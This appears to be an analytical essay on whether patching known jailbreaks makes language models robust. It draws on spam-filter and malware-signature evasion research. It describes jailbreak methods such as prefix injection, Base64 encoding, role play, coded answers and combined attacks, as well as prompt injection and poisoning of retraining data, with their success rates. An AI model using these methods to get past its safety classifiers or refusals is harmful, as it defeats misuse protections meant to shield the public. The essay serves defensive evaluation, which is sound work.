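# Do patches against known jailbreaks make language models more robust?

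## What a patch against a known attack is and how to judge it

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next fragment of text across a large collection of documents. Some of those documents contain malicious code or instructions for crimes, and filtering does not catch all of them. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) points out that the safety measures a developer adds later suppress what the model learns from them without removing it. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model use this knowledge to give help its safety rules forbid.

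When developers learn of a jailbreak, they usually respond with a pattern-specific patch. They train the model, or a filter around it, on examples of the known attack so that the system refuses prompts of that kind. A patch that stops the original prompt may not stop the next one an attacker writes after seeing the refusal.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In refusal training, these are harmful requests paired with refusals. Each pair shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model is more likely to refuse similar prompts. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which people or another model score the replies and training makes high-scoring replies more common. Both methods teach the model which prompts to refuse through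 examples rather than an explicit rule, so its behavior on prompts very different from those examples is an incidental result of training.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the model o3 two wordings of the same question about igniting pyrotechnics. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the slightly more sinister one. For GPT-5, they changed the training reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so a clearly dangerous answer gets a reward of zero however innocent the question sounded. In a controlled comparison, this made the model safer on ambiguous requests and left it about as safe as before on openly malicious ones. The model still learns from examples, though, so unfamiliar prompts remain a problem.

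### The two places for a patch

A developer can patch the model's weights by adding examples of the new jailbreak, paired with refusals, to the fine-tuning data and training again. Or the developer can retrain a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system from Anthropic, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic trains both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it can revise when a new threat appears.

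Many systems apply patches to both the model and its classifiers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds every newly discovered jailbreak to the training data of its assistant and classifiers, and updates all of these models every 24 hours.

A classifier cannot block what it cannot interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways attackers got past Anthropic's earlier filters. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the answer. The researchers responded by giving a single classifier both sides of the conversation, which goes beyond adding more examples of codes. Human testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000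 queries against the old filters, and they found 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the drop is weak evidence on its own. The search times also suggest that the new filter is harder to beat. Against the old filters, testers found four universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across most forbidden requests in a field, after 27 hours on average. Against the new filter they found one, after 100 hours.

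### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an explanation that later work often uses. It tested 30 jailbreak methods on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and traced the successes to two faults.

They call one of them *competing objectives*. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Prefix injection, for instance, tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such a phrase. This worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the success rate fell to 6%.

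The other fault is *mismatched generalization*. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so there are prompts it can understand but has never learned to refuse. Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, was the clearest example. Encoding requests in Base64 worked as an attack 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the encoded text, and 34% of the time on GPT-4, a more capable model that could.

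Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not fix either fault, because the conflict between aims comes from what training optimizes, and each new ability creates cases that safety training does not yet cover. They apply the same reasoning to filters, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 will pass a Base64 request to a model that can. The evidence for this account is indirect because the companies kept their models closed, but the account fits the controls and leads to predictions about patches.

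A patch adds missing training examples, so it should stop the known prompt, light rewordings of it, and the same technique used for a different harmful request. There is much less reason to expect it to stop another encoding, or a prompt that sets helpfulness against safety in another way, because the developer still wants the model to follow instructions and will not train that tendency away. Combinations of attacks should be even harder to stop. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, prefix injection succeeded on none of the requests, an attack that rules out the usual refusal phrases succeeded on 16%, and Base64 succeeded on 38%. All three together succeeded on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by combining techniques that a model resists individually to push a prompt outside what its safety training covers.

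Claude v1.3 is also an early example of a patch in a deployed model. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including one that succeeded on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. The model even refused a harmless control question placed in the same role-play prompt. But the training did little for the model's overall resistance. An attacker who could choose among 28 methods for each request could get answers to all 32 requests.

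*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct test, using attacks that leave harmful text unfinished for the model to continue. Safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished text did not carry over to most of the others, and on most of those the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour, went up. The model had apparently learned surface features of the examples. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) aims for something closer to what a developer wants, which is the same refusal whether a harmful request is stated plainly or disguised.

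### Three possible outcomes

A patch *generalizes* if it also lowers the success of attacks it was not trained on, including ones that people devise after its release.

It *only hinders attackers* if they still get what they want but spend more time, money or attempts on it, or settle for a worse answer. The drop in answer quality can be substantial. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that evade classifiers.

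*Displacement* occurs when the attacker moves to another technique, model or route. The patched system then looks safer while much of the harm continues elsewhere. A patch can raise an attacker's costs no higher than the cost of the cheapest remaining route. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could use any of the four models would therefore need to spend only about $58 to find a jailbreak, and a further patch to the strongest model would not change that.

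### What to measure

A patch's success against the attack pattern it was trained on is the easiest thing to measure, but even that result depends on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 selected answers had only translated the request back into English. All-or-nothing scoring can also understate an attack's success. When Dhahbi and Thimmaraju gave partial credit for answers that leaked some harmful detail, the success rate across three commercial models rose from 22.6% to 52.7%.

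The next kind of test uses out-of-distribution variants, which apply the known technique in forms that the patch's training examples did not include. Without them, a tester cannot tell whether a model has learned to recognize the attack or has only memorized its wording. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI assume that providers patch widely circulated prompts, so they take the mechanism from a published jailbreak and build a new prompt around it.

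Those prompts are still static attacks, which do not change in response to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against a particular defense, which makes it a harder test and closer to what a determined adversary would do. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they left out methods that keep revising a prompt against the live target. Their result therefore covers common ready-made techniques and provides little evidence about an attacker who keeps adjusting.

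False positives, harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks, need to be counted separately, since a model that refuses everything would pass every test described so far. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) counted both missed attacks and wrongly blocked messages as failures of a filter facing an adversary. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a model of eight billion parameters only on attacks cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from about 20% to between 74% and 84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to at least 32%. A developer who published only the drop in attack success would seem to have a very good patch. Classifiers can be more selective. Cunningham and colleagues report that their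 final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

The quantity that finally matters is harm across all the routes open to an attacker, and nobody can observe it directly. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate one developer's share. In their model the expected harm is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of harmful projects people start in a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Safeguards act by delay. Work that would have taken an attacker a month now takes a month plus the time spent evading refusals, filters and bans. If that adds two hours to a project on which people will spend months, R barely moves, and if it adds a year, most of them give up.

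One of the model's assumptions is that the assistant affects risk only through time. The paper concedes that some of the assumptions are false but doesn't specify which. The model also subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. That baseline would presumably include harm done with a rival's language model, so a developer's own figures could fail to show that misuse had moved to a rival.

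### What a fifteenfold reduction buys

Suppose a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts and a patch cuts this to 2%, a 15-fold reduction. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Attempts | Chance of success before the patch | Chance of success after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 51% | 4% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
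| 35 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% |

An attacker needed about two attempts for a 50% chance of success before the patch and needs about 35 after it. Whether that is a large obstacle depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

Suppose the provider bans an account after five failed attempts. Before the patch, an attacker had an 83% chance of success with one account. Afterwards the chance is just under 10%, and the attacker needs seven accounts for an even chance. If the provider checks identities, each new account takes effort and risks exposure. This is why Clymer and colleagues propose that a separate team measure how long it takes to get around a ban, and then add that time to the effort a jailbreak requires. The patch and the ban strengthen each other here because the ban limits the number of attempts and the patch makes each one less likely to succeed.

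Now suppose that failed attempts carry no penalty and nobody sees them, as when the attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer. At ten seconds per attempt, 35 attempts take about six minutes, and a short program can make them unattended. The fifteenfold reduction gives almost no protection against someone who needs one answer. It gives somewhat more against a project that needs twenty separate answers, where the expected total rises from about 67 attempts to 1,000, but a program can make 1,000 attempts in under three hours.

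Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attempts can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives each request its own hidden probability of success. An average of 2% could then mean that two requests in a hundred always work and the rest never do, so repeating a request would not help. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 fell between that extreme and full independence. They measured prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page, to turn it against its user. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate by the 200th was 78.6%. Independent attempts would have reached that rate by the eighth.

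Repeating a request can still produce harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model, without a jailbreak. The model refused all of them when asked once. After 100 tries at each request, their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them, though some outputs were incoherent and picking the worst of 100 answers magnifies the judge's mistakes. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than one who repeats the same prompt, because the probability of success rises as the prompt improves. If the attacker finds a variant that again works 30% of the time, the patch has added only the effort of that search, and each later request takes no more effort than it did before the patch.

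## Spam filters and the senders who adapted to them

Email providers have spent more than twenty years retraining filters against spammers who rewrite their messages to evade detection. Much of the research on this concerns naive Bayes, a kind of filter that researchers first applied to spam in 1998. It is simple enough that researchers can see exactly why a patch works and where it stops working.

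### How a filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter learns from mail that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. It counts how often each word occurs in the two piles. The word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between those frequencies, so words that are commoner in spam have positive weights and words that are commoner in legitimate mail have negative ones. The score of a new message is a sum:

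score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. The "naive" part is the assumption that words occur independently of each other within each pile. This is false, but it allows the filter to add up the weights.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. With logarithms to base 2, each point doubles the odds. The operator sets the threshold at 5 points, or odds of 32 to 1, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement.

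| Word in the message | Where it is commoner | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 16 times as common in spam | +4 | 4 |
| free | 8 times as common in spam | +3 | 7 |
| order | twice as common in spam | +1 | 8 |
| meeting | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 | 6 |
| Thursday | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 | 4 |

With only the first three words, the message scores 8 and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" and "Thursday" at the bottom, the score drops to 4 and the message arrives with its offer unchanged.

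The operator can patch this by retraining on the padded messages. Once "meeting" and "Thursday" are as common in spam as in real mail, their weights fall to zero and the score returns to 8. The patch also works on advertisements for other products padded with the same two words. It doesn't help against the thousands of other innocent words a sender could use, and it raises the scores of real messages about meetings on Thursdays by 4 points. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes this side effect in an experiment where a filter retrained on padded spam leaned towards classifying messages as spam and its false positive rate rose.

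### A game with costs on both sides

By 2004 spammers were padding their messages in this way and breaking up incriminating words with punctuation, and they found new tricks whenever filters learned to catch the old ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest as a game in which each side's choices bring it both gains and losses.

In their main experiment, a delivered spam message is worth 20 units to the sender and each added word costs 1. The operator gains 1 for every message the filter classifies correctly, loses 1 for every spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message it blocks. These values fix the threshold. With the three penalties, the operator does best to block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to 1. (The framework can also charge the operator for measuring each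 feature, but in email that cost is negligible.)

The sender moves first. The gap between a message's score and the threshold is the amount of weight the sender has to remove, and the sender looks for the cheapest set of changes that removes it:

minimize Σ cost of each change, subject to Σ reduction in score ≥ gap

In the example above, the gap is 3 points, so two words worth 2 points each are enough to close it. The sender uses the lowest-cost disguise if it costs less than the 20 units a delivery is worth, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. When every word costs the same, the sender adds the most innocent words first. When costs differ, finding the exact lowest-cost disguise can be slow, but rounding the weights gives a close approximation quickly.

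The operator then replies. Knowing the sender's procedure, the operator can work out which original spam messages would have ended up as the message that has just arrived, and add up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the sender would turn into x′

A message that barely passes the old filter because it contains a few very innocent words now looks suspicious. But if the old filter would have blocked a message that a spammer could easily have disguised, the message probably didn't come from a spammer. The new filter can therefore block more spam and less legitimate mail.

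Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for a false positive set at 10, the filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

| Sender's tactic | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
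| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When senders added words to their spam, every message got past the ordinary filter. The operator's countermeasure recovered all of the loss, and false positives fell from 2 to 0. When senders swapped in synonyms, the countermeasure recovered only part of the loss.

These results come from testing a patch against exactly the attack it was built for, under generous conditions. The sender knows every weight in the old filter but does not know that the operator has changed it. The operator knows the sender's costs, budget and method. Dalvi and colleagues concede that real opponents are unlikely to know all this about each other, but think each side could make a rough guess.

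They also ran the game for more rounds, with the sender learning from each new filter. The filter that anticipated the sender did better than an ordinary one in every round, but the operator's results kept alternating between two levels. When senders overused a set of innocent words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent, and the senders dropped them. The next round of training data then contained little spam with those words, so the filter treated them as innocent again and the senders went back to them. A patch's success can therefore cause it to wear off if the operator retrains only on current attacks.

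### How many tries a sender needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the sender knows the filter. Their sender has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and a test account behind the filter. The sender queries the filter by sending a message to that account and checking whether it arrives. They asked whether the sender can find a disguise that changes the blocked message little more than necessary, without needing an unmanageable number of queries as the number of features grows.

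A sender who can test messages against a linear classifier, such as naive Bayes, can learn how to get past it with little change to the message. These classifiers add up feature weights and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous, the sender can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest change that works, for any chosen ε, with each change weighted by how undesirable the sender finds it. The sender first finds two messages that differ in a single feature and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Changing one feature at a time until the verdict flips then reveals each feature's approximate weight. Finally, the sender alters only the feature that lowers the spam score most relative to how undesirable the change is.

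Words are harder, because a word is either in a message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the sender can find a good disguise with only partial knowledge of the filter. The sender starts from the legitimate message, treats it as a heavily altered version of the advertisement, and keeps undoing alterations, or replacing two with a different one, as long as the result still gets through. If all alterations count equally, the final message has at most twice as many as the minimum needed to get through.

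They tried this on filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Against naive Bayes, a sender choosing from the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail needed a median of 34 changes and about 25,000 queries. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the median fell to 23 changes but the queries rose to 261,000. More than half of all runs ended within 17% of the minimum number of changes needed to disguise the message. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs, the method could not start because the sender never found a first pair of messages, one on each side of the threshold.

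In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied lists of words that a spammer could reuse across many messages. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as accurately as possible. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the previously blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

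| How the sender chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public collections of text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first helpful words that queries revealed | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most helpful words that queries revealed | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter did better on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam than the other filter at the same false positive rate. But it was much easier to beat with queries, because it gave a few words very large weights.

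A spammer needs to query the filter only once, before sending the messages. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. An attacker likewise needs to search for a universal jailbreak only once.

The only effective defense Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the query-based word lists reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 62.5% and 99.9%. Afterwards, the amount both filters blocked was within 1.5% of what it had been before the attack. But the test messages used words from the same lists as the retraining messages, so the experiment didn't test whether retraining protects against a new list, which a spammer could obtain with a few thousand queries. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that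 operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### Senders who write the training data

Retraining a spam filter on observed attacks lets attackers influence it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied this in 2008 with SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organization that retrains the filter every week on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write the text of some messages, and the organization correctly labels all of them as spam.

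In the simplest attack, each message contains a very long list of ordinary words. Retraining then raises the spam scores of those words, and real mail that uses them starts to look like spam. The attacker wants to make the filter so annoying that people turn it off. With a list of 90,000 words from internet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages when the attacker had written only 1% of the training messages. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

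A more precise attack targets a single future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to contain. In an inbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack messages changed the classification of 60% of the targets when the attacker guessed 30% of their words.

Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring the effect of each message before learning from it. The operator trains small filters with and without the message and discards it if it makes them noticeably worse at recognizing legitimate mail. In a small trial, this caught every word-list message and discarded no ordinary spam. It could not detect the targeted messages, because they harm the filter's handling of a message that has not arrived yet. A second defense adjusted the filter's thresholds after each retraining. That kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter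 then labelled nearly all spam "unsure".

A developer who adds newly observed jailbreaks to a model's training data is exposed in the same way, because attackers write those examples. An attacker could send many obvious jailbreaks framed around a harmless subject, and a careless patch would teach the model to refuse that subject. Something similar can happen by accident, as when Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question because it came inside a role-play prompt. It is uncertain how far the spam result applies here, because a developer can choose which examples to train on and add harmless ones on the same subject. Testing how each batch affects harmless requests would catch a broad attack but could easily miss a narrow one.

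### How an old filter does on newer spam

In a master's thesis at the University of Oregon, *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained filters on one year's spam and tested them on other years between 2000 and 2016. The accuracy of the filter trained on spam from 2000 fell steeply after 2001, then leveled off. Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 did well in every year, and a filter trained on all the years did best.

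The steep drop fits the change in vocabulary. "Viagra", "free" and "money" were among the strongest signs of spam in 2000 and 2001 but mattered much less later, when Russian web addresses and foreign character encodings took their place. However, the archive held far fewer messages from 2000 than from later years, so that filter may have had too little training data.

The good results of the later filters are hard to interpret too. Every filter used the same legitimate mail, from employees of the energy company Enron in about 2000 and 2001. The names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of a legitimate message, so a filter could have done well by recognizing Enron's mail, however much the spam had changed. None of these spammers had faced the filters in the thesis, so the test measures how far spam drifted in general. Malware detectors also decay as the programs they look for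 change, and I expect any detector to decay faster when attackers can test against it.

Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda also simulated a spammer who, in each round, altered messages within a limited budget to beat the current filter, after which the operator retrained it. When the spammer removed incriminating words, the best filters were those trained on the altered messages from all earlier rounds. When the spammer added innocent words, filters trained on all the earlier mail did about equally well whether or not that mail included altered messages, and filters trained only on the latest round did poorly. Keeping old examples should also help against the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found, in which abandoned words become useful again.

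### Measures beyond the text of the message

Spam still made up 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Most people see little of it. Kumaran (2023) wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through, or roughly one for every 170 users, based on tech360.tv's figure of 2.5 billion users.

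That success rate is for all of Gmail's defenses, which check more than a message's text. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes a provider that first verifies which domain a message comes from, using SPF (a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain) and DomainKeys (a cryptographic signature). The provider then scores the domain on its past behavior. Rewording an advertisement doesn't improve that score, so a spammer whose domain has a bad record needs another domain.

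Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022, and Kumaran reports that unauthenticated messages to its users fell by 75%. In 2024 it added rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below a set rate. According to Google's figures in tech360.tv, users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a drop of 65%. Some of those messages were presumably legitimate mail from badly configured systems, and spammers can authenticate domains they own, so spam itself could have fallen by much less.

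*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) describes how blacklists of sending addresses and the closure of open mail servers pushed spammers towards webmail accounts and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. When defenders blacklisted the links in spam, spammers sent readers through chains of redirects.

The same researchers looked for something spammers could not replace so easily. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, identified the shops behind them, and made more than 100 purchases to see where the money went. A new domain cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers cost between $5 and $200. But a new bank account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Levchenko and colleagues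 suggested that the banks issuing customers' cards refuse certain payments to such banks. Spammers who added words to their messages had often moved faster than defenders, but defenders could update a list of these banks faster than spammers could find new ones. The researchers, quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*, called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

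Card networks and the owners of counterfeited brands soon tried a version of this. Investigators bought goods from the shops, identified the accounts that took the money, and complained to the card networks, which put pressure on the banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programs over two years and recorded what happened after an account went out of use:

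| Next purchase from the same program | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Did not succeed | 21% | 18% |

Most programs that drew a complaint moved to another bank. This was displacement again, but it was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a program that lost its account could forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1 million. Savage (2013) put the spam business's profit margin at 16.3%, so a 10% holdback equals about three-fifths of the profit on the sales it covers.

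The effect depended on how thoroughly the complainants pursued the sellers. They pursued every counterfeit software program and each new account it opened, and by late 2011 programs were announcing that they had closed. Online pharmacies faced less complete pressure and mostly survived. Some began to demand photo identification or prescriptions to keep investigators out, which also drove away customers. One advertiser said that only about 10% of orders were going through. The screening also makes the figures harder to interpret, because some test purchases may have failed when a shop recognized the buyer as an investigator.

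The timing helps separate the effect of these measures from that of the filters. In 2010, after years of filtering, spam-advertised shops still took orders through ordinary card payments. Filters had kept the advertisements from most recipients but had not made the business unprofitable. The programs selling software closed when they lost their banks. However, McCoy and colleagues tracked payments rather than the volume of spam, and Kaspersky's figure for 2025 suggests that other senders kept the volume high.

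Spammers who sell goods have to collect money from many strangers, so defenders can act against their merchant accounts as well as filter their email. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a language model needs no merchant account. The closest equivalent is the account used to access the model, but a downloaded model does not require one.

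## Malware signatures and programs that change their form

Unlike spam, malware (software written to do harm) must run on the victim's computer, so antivirus companies can examine what a program does as well as what its file contains. For a long time, their most popular products mainly checked the file's contents, which virus writers learned to change.

### What a signature matches

An antivirus signature is a description of known malware that a scanner compares with each file it checks. The strictest kind is a hash, a number of fixed length computed from all the bytes in a file. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so false positives are extremely rare. But changing a single byte of the file defeats the signature, according to *File hash signatures*, part of the manual for the free antivirus program ClamAV.

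A byte-string signature is a fragment of the malware's own code. It still matches if the attacker changes other parts of the file, and it can catch a family of viruses that share it. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* also allows wildcards, which stand for bytes that may vary.

Wildcards catch more variants but increase the risk of false positives. Suppose a signature has eight fixed bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random data would match at a given position with probability 1/256⁸, or about one in 18 billion billion. If wildcards replace four of those bytes, the probability rises to 1/256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion. A scanner that checks a million random files of a million bytes each would then find about 230 false matches. Real programs have far more in common with each other than random files do, so analysts need to choose fragments that harmless programs are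 unlikely to contain.

### How programs change their bytes

Attackers can hide a program from these signatures by packing it. They compress or encrypt the program and attach a small routine that restores it when it runs. A scanner that reads the file finds only the routine and some scrambled data.

In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a white paper from the antivirus company Symantec, Ször and Ferrie describe how virus writers developed this idea. Early encrypted viruses such as Cascade carried the same decryption routine in every copy, so the routine could serve as a signature. Memorial, a virus for Windows 95, could build 96 different decryption routines, and polymorphic viruses can generate endless new ones.

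All these viruses have to decrypt themselves before they can act, and the decrypted code is largely the same in every copy. Antivirus companies therefore built emulators, which are simulated computers where a scanner can safely run a suspicious program until it decrypts itself. An ordinary signature can then identify the virus.

Metamorphic viruses rewrite themselves in each generation by replacing instructions with equivalent ones, inserting instructions that do nothing, or changing the order of their parts, so they have no constant code to uncover. The number of possible forms is a poor guide to how hard such a virus is to detect. The Ghost virus shuffled its ten subroutines into any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, but a search string could still find it. The Zperm viruses changed so thoroughly that no search string could find them in a file or in memory, and scanners needed special procedures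 to recognize them.

### Three scanners and eight disguised viruses

Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, measured how well commercial scanners detected viruses with much simpler disguises. They took eight viruses written in Visual Basic and confirmed that Norton AntiVirus, Sophos Antivirus and McAfee Virus Scan detected all of them unmodified. Their software then produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus by renaming variables, inserting useless code, reordering instructions or encoding parts of the program. The variants still did everything the originals did.

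McAfee's scanner caught nearly all the variants with renamed variables but missed many more of those changed by reordering or encoding. The researchers also worked out which parts of a virus each scanner used as its signature. For four viruses, the table gives the signature's size as a share of the virus, followed by the share of variants the scanner missed.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
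| Anna Kournikova | 3%, missed 12% | 41%, missed 12% | 100%, missed 75% |
| Melissa | 100%, missed 87% | 100%, missed 100% | 23%, missed 5% |
| Lucky2 | 6%, missed 85% | 100%, missed 100% | 22%, missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%, missed 56% | 100%, missed 100% | 20%, missed 38% |

When the signature covered the whole virus, scanners missed at least 75% of the variants. Shorter signatures usually did better, but Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single line and still missed 85%. A short signature helps only if the disguise leaves the code it matches unchanged.

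These attacks were static because the software chose its changes at random. Even at the lowest miss rate in the table, 5%, an attacker who could test variants privately would find an undetected one after about 20 tries. The sample was small and the viruses were all written in one language, so the figures are weak evidence of which scanner was best, and Christodorescu and Jha warn against using them to rank scanners.

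The scanners' official certification did not measure this weakness. Testing laboratories required products to detect every virus known to be spreading and at least 90% of other known viruses. Christodorescu and Jha pointed out in a talk on the work that this tested scanners only on existing malware. A developer who tests a patch only on the jailbreak that prompted it makes the same mistake.

The researchers also encountered a false positive. After they listed the signatures in a draft of their paper, one author's antivirus program classified that part of the document as infected and quarantined it. The program had matched the signatures, although the text could not infect anything.

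### What Cohen proved

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already shown that no scanner can be perfect. Suppose a procedure D correctly classifies every program as a virus or not a virus. An attacker could then write a program C that runs D on C itself and follows this rule:

C infects other programs if and only if D classifies C as harmless.

If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

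The proof rules out only a procedure that always gives an answer and is always right. Real scanners can tolerate some errors. Cohen noted that for any given virus there is a scheme that can detect it, and for any given scheme there is a virus that can evade it. A scanner could catch every virus by blocking every program that might modify another, but it would also block a great deal of useful software.

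The proof does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because a model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a perfect filter is logically possible if people can agree on what it should block. Cohen's practical point still applies, because an attacker who can test inputs against a fixed filter can search for one it misses. Malware writers do this routinely. *Trident*, a 2026 paper on malware detection, cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

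### From form to behaviour

Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues argued in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* that the basic fault of pattern matching is that it ignores what instructions do. A behavioural signature instead describes actions, such as copying a program into other programs or changing protected files. Renaming variables or reordering code does not change these actions, so a virus writer who wants to evade the signature has to give up part of the attack or carry it out another way.

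But a scanner has to observe the behaviour first. Emulation is slow, as Perriot, in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, points out, and attackers can make it slower. A virus called Bistro could run through millions of useless steps before its real code, to exhaust the emulator. Other viruses check whether they are in an emulator and change their behaviour if they are, according to Lakhotia, Kapoor and Uday (2005), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*

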